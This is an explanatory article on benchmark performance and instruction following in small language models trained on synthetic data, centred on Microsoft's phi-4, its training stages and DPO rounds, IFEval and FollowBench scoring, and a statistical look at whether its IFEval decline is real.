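# Benchmark performance and instruction following in small language models trained on synthetic data

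## Small models, synthetic data and the two kinds of test

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A small language model has comparatively few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The term has no agreed boundary; here it means a model of up to about 14 billion parameters. Such models are cheap to run, and some fit on a phone. Since 2023 several developers have trained them largely on synthetic data, meaning text that another language model wrote or rewrote. These models have done well on academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH and GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They have been less consistent at instruction following, which means meeting explicit requirements in a prompt, such as a word limit or a table format.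 Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, outscored its teacher model, whose output it was trained on, in science and competition mathematics, but fell well behind the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size at following instructions. Explanations of that gap attribute it to different stages of training, so those stages are described first.

### The stages of training

Pretraining takes most of the computing. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) pretrained phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens (*Phi-4 Technical Report*). Pretraining produces a base model, which has most of the knowledge it will ever have but continues text rather than answering requests.

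Midtraining keeps the same prediction task as pretraining but changes the text, usually to include more mathematics, code, long documents and material formatted as instructions. Developers use the word loosely. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that some use it to mean adding long documents and more languages, while others mean a controlled shift in the mix of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning that is shorter than the first and longer than the second. Midtraining uses far less text than pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one 7-billion-parameter model, for which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining and another 50 billion of long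 documents.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. SFT for phi-4 used about 8 billion tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes answers that pass more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR and applied it to mathematics and precise instruction following. A program can check a word limit as easily as a sum, so RLVR can train instruction following directly. Developers do not always use all three methods. For example, phi-4 had one round of SFT and two of DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

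### Where model-written text enters

Synthetic pretraining text is often a rewritten web page. Abdin and colleagues used about 290 billion tokens of such rewrites for phi-4. A model can also generate text from little more than a topic. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for example, describes making "textbooks" by drawing keywords at random from a web crawl, then prompting a model for a chapter on them, with definitions, worked examples and perhaps exercises.

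Midtraining also uses rewritten text. For that stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had the open model Qwen3 rewrite a collection of mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens. In a short trial run, this text raised the score on MATH by 18.5 points and on GSM8K by 27.4, compared with the starting checkpoint. The midtraining data also included generated questions and answers, such as reading-comprehension questions that a model wrote about Wikipedia passages. To raise the MATH score, the team generated 100 new problems in the style of each of MATH's 7,500 training problems, which improved the score by 13.2 points in a trial run. Distilled reasoning is also common in midtraining. A stronger model solves a problem step by step, and the student trains on the steps as well as the answer. Ettinger and colleagues collected such traces from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on problems whose answers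 a Python program could check, and discarded those with wrong final answers.

In post-training, models can judge text as well as generate it. For phi-4's SFT data, Abdin and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt and had a model pick the best. For the larger DPO round, they collected about 850,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself, and used GPT-4o's scores for accuracy, style and detail to choose the better answer in each pair. Models are also used to select prompts for reinforcement learning. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generating SFT and DPO data for Olmo 3 and filtering out prompts that the model already passed too often took about 4.9 million GPU-hours.

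The amount of synthetic text used in pretraining has grown. Synthetic text, repeated nearly 14 times, made up 40% of phi-4's pretraining tokens, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%. In November 2026, *K2-Horizon*, from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, described a family of models whose pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters were trained on 22 trillion tokens in all.

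The two teams disagree about how much errors in synthetic data matter. Abdin and colleagues ran generated code to validate it, and found that minor mistakes in source passages could make the text derived from them much worse. The K2 Team leaves most of its synthetic mathematics and code unchecked and focuses on variety instead. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of correct tokens.

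### From phi-1 to phi-3

Makers of small models turned to synthetic text because it seemed to make models more capable for their size. Microsoft's phi series began with phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined samples of public code and found that much of it was poor teaching material because it depended on other files, consisted of boilerplate, or buried algorithms in undocumented functions. They trained phi-1 on about 6 billion tokens of the more instructive code and just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5, then on 180 million tokens of generated exercises. phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, which was about twelve times larger and trained on over a hundred times as much data.

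Much of the gain came from the exercises, since the same model scored 29% before training on them. Each exercise described a function for the model to complete, as HumanEval problems do. The team took steps to keep out exercises resembling HumanEval's own problems, but the format was still the same. Gunasekar and colleagues also gave an early warning that a model simply prompted for a textbook or a set of exercises will repeat the same concepts and solutions with minor changes. To avoid this, they varied the topic, the intended reader and the function names in their prompts.

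In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to everyday reasoning. Their phi-1.5 was the same size as phi-1, and its only non-synthetic training data was those 6 billion tokens of filtered code. It scored 40.2% on GSM8K by writing short programs, compared with 14.6% for Llama 2 7B and under 3% for a version of phi-1.5 trained only on filtered web text and code. Although phi-1.5 had no instruction tuning, Li and colleagues noted that it could follow instructions, "but not perfectly". They tentatively attributed this ability to the exercises and answers in its textbooks.

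phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models 25 times larger by Microsoft's account. Then came phi-3-mini, the subject of Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), which scored 69% on MMLU with 3.8 billion parameters and ran offline on an iPhone 14. Its makers reasoned that a small model has limited room, so they removed web pages such as the result of a particular football match in order to leave capacity for reasoning. The main results table covers more than twenty tests. None of them is built to check explicit constraints, although IFEval, now the most used test of that kind, had come out five months earlier.

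Abdin and colleagues later added two arguments for synthetic data. First, the next token in human writing may depend on reasoning that never appears on the page. For example, a worked solution may open with its answer, which the author found last. Text written by a model has no such jumps, because the model predicted each token from the ones before it. Second, synthetic text resembles the chats in which the finished model will be used. If a fact appears only in web forums, the model may be unable to recall it in a chat.

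### A right answer and a met requirement

Academic benchmarks measure whether a model's answer is correct. On MMLU the model must favour the right option, on MATH it must reach the right final value, and on HumanEval it must write a function that passes a set of test cases. The answer's format matters only because the test program has to find the answer, and testers sometimes relax even that requirement. For example, Abdin and colleagues scored the phi-4 base model on MMLU by the probabilities it gave to the options, because base models follow instructions too poorly for a test that requires a set format.

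In an instruction-following test, a model earns credit for meeting a requirement. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such test, IFEval. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests a name, a location and a year in under 487 words. The checking program only counts the words, so an answer within the limit would pass even if it gave the wrong name or left out the year.

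Scores on one kind of test can therefore improve while scores on the other do not. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of picking a smaller, better set of SFT examples. Selection improved knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set consistently gave higher IFEval scores.

### IFEval and its four scores

Zhou and colleagues wanted a test without human graders, who are slow and expensive, or model graders, which may be wrong. They used only verifiable constraints and wrote 25 types. Some set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid particular words, ban commas, or require capital letters throughout, valid JSON, an exact number of bullet points or a specific closing phrase.

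The team built the 541 prompts in four steps. They attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a plain request such as "write an essay". A model then flagged illogical prompts for removal, such as one asking for five paragraphs in under 20 words. A model also rephrased the remaining prompts so that familiarity with one wording would not raise a model's score. The team then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

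Scoring starts from single constraints. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ meets its constraint $j$ and 0 if it does not, let $n_i$ be the number of constraints in prompt $i$, and let $P$ be the number of prompts. Then

$$\text{prompt-level} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{instruction-level} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

The prompt-level score counts a prompt only if the answer meets every constraint in it, while the instruction-level score counts each constraint separately. Suppose one prompt asks for an email that is under 100 words, has no commas and ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". The answer meets the first two constraints but gets the ending wrong. A second prompt has one constraint, and the answer meets it. The prompt-level score is 50%, because one of the two prompts is fully satisfied, and the instruction-level score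 is 75%, because three of the four constraints are met.

Both scores come in a strict and a loose form. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also checks it after removing asterisks used for bold or italics, deleting the first line (to skip "Sure, here it is:"), deleting the last line, and every combination of these changes. The answer passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. If the email in the example failed only because the model had put its closing sentence in bold, both loose scores would be 100%. Loose scoring can also wrongly pass an answer that exceeds the word limit, if deleting the first line makes it short enough, and Zhou and colleagues offer it only as a complement to strict scoring.

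In the first IFEval results, GPT-4 scored from 76.9% (prompt-level, strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level, loose) depending on the measure, and Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored from 43.1% to 59.1%. Published figures follow different conventions. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the average of all four scores, while the K2 Team averages the two strict ones. *Jais 2* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a version that gives zero to any answer in the wrong language. IFEval scores from different sources are therefore hard to compare unless each source states how it calculated them.

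### FollowBench and the model as judge

Many ordinary requests fall outside what a short program can check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, took in constraints of content, situation, style, format and example pattern, in 820 instructions. They built these by adding one constraint at a time to a plain request, up to five. "Why can I see the moon during the day?" becomes the same question with a table required, then with a table whose explanations stay within 20 words. At level $n$, with $m$ instructions of $n$ constraints each, the test has two main scores:

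$$\text{HSR} = \frac{\text{instructions with every constraint met}}{m}, \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{\text{constraints met}}{m \times n}.$$

The hard satisfaction rate (HSR) corresponds to IFEval's prompt-level score and the soft satisfaction rate (SSR) to its instruction-level score. The two rates are equal at level 1 but differ widely by level 5. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, scored 60.8% on both at level 1, but 23.9% on HSR and 49.0% on SSR at level 5. A third measure counts how many consecutive levels a model satisfies, starting from level 1, and even GPT-4 averaged just 3.3.

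Programs scored the closed questions, and GPT-4 scored the open-ended ones. Its prompt showed the original request and each added constraint in turn, and it marked each constraint as met or not. On 100 sampled cases, these verdicts agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, slightly above the 85% at which the experts agreed among themselves. When Jiang and colleagues instead had GPT-4 rate overall quality out of ten, and counted any score above five as full compliance, agreement with the experts fell to 67%. Overall quality ratings are thus a poor measure of instruction following, which matters when preference data are based on general ratings of accuracy and style.

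One drawback of using a model as judge is that it may grade its own answers, as GPT-4 did in the comparison, where it ranked first. Results also depend on the choice of judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) ran FollowBench with GPT-4o-mini as judge, so its figures are not directly comparable with the originals.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

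People often describe the gap as a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. "Trade-off" can refer to three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that one model beats another on knowledge or reasoning but does worse at following instructions. Jiang and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B beat LLaMA2-Chat-7B on MMLU (49.8 to 45.8) and on a set of reasoning tasks (43.4 to 35.6) but had a lower hard satisfaction rate on instructions (42.4 to 46.3). Among the 13-billion-parameter versions, Vicuna led on both satisfaction rates and trailed only on consecutive levels satisfied (2.1 to 2.2). Establishing such a gap requires the same tests, the same scoring and models at a comparable stage of training. The K2 Team's 0.9-billion-parameter model beats Qwen3.5-0.8B on a hard mathematics contest (12.3% to 0.2%) and trails it on IFEval (43.1% to 61.0%), but the K2 checkpoint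 had been trained only through midtraining, while the Qwen model was finished. Against Qwen's base model, K2's leads on IFEval too (43.1% to 38.9%). Even a fair comparison would not establish the cause, because two developers' models differ in far more than their share of synthetic text.

A stronger claim is that one model got worse at following instructions after a particular training step. Supporting it requires checkpoints from before and after the step, identical scoring, and a fall larger than chance would explain. Attributing the fall to the step's content also requires a control run with the same amount of other training. In the K2 Team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the third stage of midtraining raised the score on the same mathematics contest from 89.2% to 91.9%, while strict prompt-level IFEval fell from 88.7% to 86.3%. The fall was 13 of 541 prompts, and each score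 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the apparent trade-off could be due to chance. In the next stage both scores rose, to 92.5% and 90.6%.

The strongest claim is that no known recipe avoids the conflict between the two kinds of test. Supporting it would take a wide search, at a fixed model size and training budget, in which every gain on one kind of test came with a loss on the other. Ettinger and colleagues ran a small search of this kind on other abilities. With 100 billion tokens of midtraining, a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 65.9 on general question answering, while their final mix scored 57.3 and 73.1. They call this a real trade-off, which it is for those mixes. But all six groups of tests improved between their first and fifth attempts at a mix, so better data had raised the scores that could be reached together.

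One good counterexample can disprove a claim of this third kind. The K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model, with nearly half its pretraining text synthetic, scores 87.6% on the mathematics contest and 88.2% on strict prompt-level IFEval. A model of that size can therefore train heavily on synthetic text and still score well on both tests, though IFEval covers only 25 kinds of instruction and many developers now train on similar ones.

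## Phi-4: strong reasoning scores and weak instruction following

Few developers have documented the gap between academic scores and instruction following as openly as Microsoft did for phi-4. Abdin and colleagues published the model's high academic scores alongside its poor instruction-following score and tracked both through post-training. They called the poor score a "real weakness", suggested a cause, and described the training data in enough detail for outsiders to test part of that suggestion.

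### The training data

Phi-4's pretraining mix had five sources. In the table, an epoch is one full pass through a source.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources, such as academic papers and books | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

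Some of the code was also synthetic, so models generated more than 55% of the text in the mix. The synthetic text other than code came from only 580 billion distinct tokens, repeated many times.

The team built about 50 types of synthetic dataset, each with its own chain of prompts and seeds, the source material a model works from. Some seeds were passages from web pages with educational value, which the team scored for factual and reasoning content. Other seeds were questions from websites and forums. A model wrote several answers to each question, and the team dropped the question if all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear). For the remaining questions, the team treated the most common answer as correct. The team also found chains of deduction in books, papers and code, and turned the steps into questions and answers.

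Models then rewrote the seeds as exercises, discussions or worked reasoning, and often criticised and revised the result. In one published example, a model turned a passage about stress and DNA methylation into a multiple-choice question. The critic scored it low because it required no outside knowledge and its wrong options were not misleading enough. The next version added cortisol and the hormone system behind the stress response, but the critic still rated it too easy for advanced undergraduates, so the model revised it again.

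One technique, instruction reversal, came closer to teaching instruction following. A model reads existing code and writes an instruction that could have produced it. The team kept a pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original. However, these instructions describe a problem for a program to solve, not requirements such as a word limit or a table layout. The team's four principles for synthetic data were diversity, complexity, accuracy and step-by-step reasoning, and the rubrics for revision concentrated on reasoning and factual accuracy. The SFT data covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, conversation, safety and the model's identity, along with 40 languages, but the team did not list instruction following as a separate domain.

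### Phi-4 and its peers

Abdin and colleagues compared phi-4 with the 14-billion-parameter versions of its predecessor phi-3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and with several larger models, including its teacher, GPT-4o. Their tests included ArenaHard, in which a GPT-4 model judges answers to open-ended chat requests; DROP, which tests reading comprehension; and SimpleQA, which consists of questions about obscure facts.

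| Test | phi-3 14B | phi-4 14B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.2 | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 44.6 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 77.9 | 84.8 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 67.8 | 82.6 | 72.1 | 90.6 |
| ArenaHard | 45.8 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 75.6 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 75.5 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| SimpleQA | 7.6 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |
| IFEval | 57.9 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Phi-4 beat the Qwen model on nine of twelve public tests and lost on DROP, SimpleQA and IFEval. The team considers the DROP and SimpleQA scores misleading, but does not say the same of the IFEval score. Before the SimpleQA test, it had deliberately trained phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer. A model that always guesses might get 6% right and 94% wrong. After learning to decline, it might get 3% right and 3% wrong, and leave the rest unanswered. Most users would prefer the model that declines, but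 the test's formula gives it a slightly lower score.

Two later reports give phi-4 IFEval scores close to the 63.0% in the original phi-4 report. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 62.1% for phi-4 and 81.0% for Qwen 2.5 14B. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) averaged three runs and got 62.3% for phi-4. Both used strict scoring, and the Qwen team specifies the prompt-level version. The original report does not name its version, but its score is so close to the other two that it was probably strict and prompt-level as well.

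Phi-4's lead in mathematics is less certain than its deficit on IFEval. The Qwen team reports that phi-4 scored 80.8 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, while Qwen 2.5 14B scored 83.4. The team's GPQA results still favour phi-4, by 56.1 to 45.5. However, its phi-4 scores for GPQA and ArenaHard match Microsoft's to the decimal, so the team may have copied them, in which case they add no new evidence.

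In the same tables, Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, scores only 54.8 on MATH-500 and 32.8 on GPQA but 75.0% on IFEval, about 13 points above phi-4. Phi-4's IFEval score falls between those of the 3-billion-parameter (58.2%) and 7-billion-parameter (71.2%) Qwen 2.5 models. On Multi-IF, an instruction-following test in eight languages, phi-4 trails Qwen 2.5 14B by a smaller margin, 49.5 to 55.5.

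Test conditions can change IFEval scores substantially. For instance, Qwen3-14B without its reasoning mode gets 84.8% in the Qwen team's report but 76.5% in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), which always took the model's most probable next token instead of sampling. An eight-point gap between scores from different reports would therefore mean little. Phi-4's deficit is about twice as large, and it appears within two separate tables, each from a single team.

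### Pivotal-token DPO

Phi-4's two rounds of DPO rewarded different things. The first used pivotal token search, a method the team invented on the premise that the success of a long solution often depends on a few tokens.

Let $Q$ be a question and $t_1, \dots, t_i$ the first $i$ tokens of an answer. To estimate the chance of success from that point, the team had a model finish the answer many times and counted the endings that were correct. The effect of token $t_i$ is the change it makes to that chance:

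$$\Delta_i = p(\text{success} \mid Q, t_1, \dots, t_i) - p(\text{success} \mid Q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

A token is pivotal if $|\Delta_i|$ reaches a set threshold. Testing every token would take a lot of compute, so the search splits the answer in two, measures the change across each part, and keeps splitting only the parts where the change is large. It can miss a pivotal token if a rise and a fall in the same part cancel out.

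Abdin and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o solving a MATH problem about the roots of a cubic equation. At the start, 31% of attempts succeed. When the model is about to describe the unknown coefficient in terms of the product of the roots, its chance of success is 42%. It then writes "negative", which gives the product the right sign, and the chance rises to 93%. Soon afterwards it begins to write the product out in brackets, a riskier route, and the chance drops from 95% to 71%.

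In ordinary DPO, this solution could serve as a preferred answer because it ends correctly. Training would then also reinforce the risky step, and would do so strongly because the model had given that token a probability of only 12%. Pivotal-token DPO avoids this by comparing single tokens. Each training pair has the same question and the same beginning of an answer, followed by one token that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. The worse token need not be a mistake. In one pair, where the model is clearing fractions from an equation, "cross-multiplying" is preferred to "multiplying both sides by". Both are valid, but the model makes fewer errors after "cross-multiplying".

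The team restricted the search to questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, where pivotal tokens are more common. The round used about 250,000 pairs, 84% of them from multiple-choice questions or mathematics and most of the rest from programming. It rewarded correct final answers. One of the published programming prompts tells the model to reply only with code, but such tasks are usually checked with test cases, which examine what the function returns. The method could in principle reward instruction following if a constraint checker decided success, but the team did not build phi-4's pairs that way.

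### Judge-guided DPO

The second round compared complete answers, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5 for accuracy, style and detail. Before scoring, it had to list the faults in each answer and say whether they came from poor comprehension, logic, facts or style. The team appears to have chosen the better answer by its accuracy score in about two-thirds of the pairs, and by the average of all three scores in most of the others.

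Judges did not rate compliance with explicit requirements separately. A judge could treat a broken word limit as a fault of style or accuracy, and the prompt did mention requests for a particular level of detail. But a longer answer could also score higher on detail, which would offset its lower score for style. Jiang and colleagues had already found, with FollowBench, that general quality ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer meets its constraints.

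Abdin and colleagues measured the model after SFT, after each kind of DPO alone, and after both:

| Test | After SFT | Pivotal-token DPO only | Judge-guided DPO only | Both (final phi-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| ArenaHard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
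| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The gain on MATH came almost entirely from the pivotal-token round. Both rounds raised the ArenaHard score, but the judge-guided round raised it more. This is unsurprising, because one GPT-4 model had chosen that round's training pairs and another scored the test. Phi-4's ArenaHard score also depends on the judge. It fell from 75.4 to 68.1 when Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues used a different one.

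The largest loss in the table is on DROP, where judge-guided DPO alone lowered the SFT score by 11 points. This may be because the judge rewarded detail while DROP requires short answers, though the team did not test this. The IFEval score fell by 3.2 points, which people could cite as proof that training for reasoning made phi-4 worse at following instructions.

### Whether the fall on IFEval is real

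IFEval has only 541 prompts, and a different set of similar prompts would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for this uncertainty. For a test of $n$ questions marked pass or fail, a score of $s$ has the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For phi-4's final score this is $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37 / 541}$, or 2.1 points, and for the SFT checkpoint it is 2.0. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

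$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}.$$

The fall is 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 2.5. By this calculation, the apparent decline could easily be due to chance.

The calculation is too cautious, however, because both checkpoints answered the same prompts. If they mostly pass and fail the same ones, the difference between them is more certain than the separate scores suggest. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison:

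$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results, prompt by prompt. With $r = 0.5$ the standard error is about 2.1 points, and the fall is still within the range of chance. With $r$ above roughly 0.7 it would pass the usual 95% threshold.

The fall is a net loss of 17 prompts. If DPO changed the result on fewer than about 75 prompts (say 45 lost and 28 gained), the decline is probably real. If it changed the result on 150, a net loss of 17 is unremarkable. Two checkpoints of one model might well differ on fewer than about 75 prompts, but checking this would require the prompt-by-prompt results, and Microsoft published only totals.

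If the scores were instruction-level after all, the sample would be larger, since the 541 prompts contain 834 constraints according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). The simple formula would then give 1.7 points for the final score. That figure would probably be too low, because constraints in the same prompt apply to the same answer and tend to succeed or fail together.

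All three DPO checkpoints score 63.0%, but all three comparisons use the same SFT score. If the SFT checkpoint happened to do well on these prompts, every later model would appear to have declined. Repeated runs would help rule out luck in the answers themselves. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that pairing the models and averaging over many answers per question cuts the standard error on HumanEval from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

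The same standard should apply to the gains. GPQA rose 8.8 points, but the version Microsoft used has only 198 questions, so an unpaired comparison would leave that rise uncertain too. MMLU-Pro's rise of 8.5 points is better evidence that DPO improved academic performance, because that benchmark has roughly 12,000 questions. The gap between phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 14B on IFEval is 15.7 points, with an unpaired standard error of 2.7, so it is also too large to attribute to sampling error alone.

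### Microsoft's diagnosis

Abdin and colleagues wrote that phi-4 "has trouble strictly following instructions", particularly about format. When a user asks for a strict table, a set bullet structure or an exact style, the model may produce something else. They attributed this "in part" to synthetic data aimed at question answering and reasoning rather than at following instructions. They were confident that synthetic data targeting instruction following would improve the model's score on it considerably.

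This explanation attributes the weak instruction following to the subject matter of the synthetic text rather than to the use of model-written text in itself, and the proposed remedy is more synthetic text. The description of the training data is consistent with this, since the principles, revision rubrics, SFT domains and both rounds of DPO all concentrate on correct and well-reasoned answers. The team also had a strong incentive to optimise for something other than instruction following, because it used PhiBench, an internal test of original questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, to guide its choice of data mix and training settings. Phi-4 beat Qwen 2.5 14B on PhiBench by 56.2 to 49.8.

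Even so, the team did not test this diagnosis by adding instruction-following data and retraining the model. Microsoft's later models provide some indirect evidence. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) credits better instruction following to curated data and improved post-training, and a version of phi-4 with further training on reasoning reached 83.4% on IFEval.

The phi-4 report acknowledges two other problems that may be related to the model's weak instruction following. Phi-4 sometimes gives long, elaborate answers to simple questions, which the team attributes to the many step-by-step solutions in its training data. This would make word limits harder to meet. On a new mathematics exam, every model in the comparison, including phi-4, often failed to put its final answer in a box as instructed, especially after a long chain of reasoning. But many of IFEval's constraints have nothing to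 do with length, and Microsoft did not publish phi-4's results by constraint type, so we can't tell from the total score whether long answers account for much of the deficit.

### What kind of trade-off this is

Phi-4 is better than Qwen 2.5 14B at graduate-level science and much worse at meeting explicit requirements. The evidence for this gap is solid because the models are the same size, both had finished post-training, and the same team tested them in the same way. However, a comparison between two developers' models cannot identify the cause.

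Evidence that instruction following declined within one line of models is much weaker. Phi-3 was already weak at it, and as Microsoft moved to more synthetic data, the IFEval score rose from 57.9% for phi-3 to 63.0% for phi-4. MATH rose by 36 points and GPQA by 25 over the same period. The IFEval gain of 5.1 points has a standard error of about 3, so instruction following improved less than MATH and GPQA scores did and may not have improved at all.

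The remaining explanation, a possible decline during DPO, accounts for little of the gap even if the decline is real. The SFT checkpoint scored 66.2% on IFEval, already 12.5 points below the finished Qwen model, so DPO could account for at most a fifth of the final gap. The decline also does not point to reasoning in particular. If training the model to prefer correct reasoning steps had weakened its instruction following, the pivotal-token round should have lowered the IFEval score more than the judge-guided round, which covered general requests, but the two had the same effect. A simpler explanation is that neither round rewarded meeting constraints, so neither maintained the model's ability to do so.

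Phi-4 is not evidence that every recipe faces this conflict, because it is a single recipe whose makers were not trying to do well on both kinds of test. Qwen3-14B, a model of the same size, soon did well on both. In the Qwen team's results, it scores 54.8 on GPQA without its reasoning mode, close to phi-4, and 84.8% on IFEval. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* reports a lower IFEval score of 76.5%, which is still well above phi-4's.

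### What the ablations measured

Microsoft varied the share of synthetic text in ablations, which are training runs that change one part of a recipe to see its effect. None of them included IFEval, so they don't show whether synthetic text weakens instruction following. Microsoft was comparing base models, which are unsuited to such a test. To measure the effect, it would have had to put each version through the same post-training and then test it.

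The ablations did show a different weakness, in factual recall. In one, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data, with more than 20 passes through each source, and compared it with phi-3's 14-billion model. The synthetic model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH and 12.1 higher on HumanEval, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, which tests such recall. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the loss shrank to 7.7 points and the gain on MATH grew to 8.1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the synthetic share, because the new model also used newer synthetic sources and was slightly smaller. But a loss on only one of eight tests suggests that the missing web pages had supplied facts that the synthetic text did not.

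More controlled runs showed the same pattern. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, kept code and acquired sources at 25% of the mix, and varied how the other 75% was split among synthetic text, rewritten web pages and ordinary web pages. Compared with the team's final mix, using only synthetic text for that 75% raised MATH by 4.0 points and lowered TriviaQA by 3.0, while combining synthetic text with ordinary web pages raised TriviaQA by 6.9 and lowered MATH by 0.7. The synthetic-heavy mixes had marginally better average scores, but the team accepted a slightly lower average to improve the model's knowledge.

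The Phi-4 Technical Report also notes that most of the difference between the chosen data mix and the synthetic-heavy ones disappeared after post-training. An effect of synthetic pretraining on instruction following might also disappear after post-training, or might only become visible then.

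## The view that uniform synthetic text weakens instruction following

Microsoft's ablations left open whether synthetic pretraining text affects instruction following once post-training is complete. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from the Chinese company Baichuan and Renmin University of China, tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model in *Unveiling the Flaws*. They continued the model's pretraining on a mix that included question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4, then applied the same SFT to the versions from before and after this step. The later version scored higher on academic tests but lower on instruction following, and the team attributes the drop to the uniform format of the synthetic text. This appears to be the most direct controlled test of that view, although it lacks one important control.

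### Pattern overfitting

Chen and colleagues call the proposed mechanism pattern overfitting. Question-and-answer pairs generated by one model share a narrow form, and a model trained on them learns the form along with the content. This shifts the model's output distribution and makes it less varied. The model then adapts less well to the many kinds of instructions introduced in SFT.

To show that the form is narrow, the team sampled 2,000 synthetic entries and 2,000 ordinary ones and plotted how often each token occurred. The synthetic text's curve had several small peaks, at tokens such as "question", "answer" and "summary". The team also ran both samples through the 2-billion-parameter model and took the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text in the model's last layer. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that places similar embeddings close together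 on a flat map. Large parts of the two groups did not overlap.

Both plots show that the two kinds of text differ, but GPT-4's authorship may not be the reason. The ordinary text came from web pages, books, research papers and code. Exam papers written by teachers would also repeat "question" and "answer", and would probably form their own cluster. The team did not compare the synthetic pairs with human-written ones, which would have separated the effect of genre from that of authorship.

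The evidence for a shift in the model's probabilities comes from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

Chen and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on 2,000 entries from each of two instruction datasets, before and after training on synthetic data. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After the training, the perplexity values had shifted and were less spread out. The team compares this to model collapse, in which rare kinds of content disappear when models train on other models' output.

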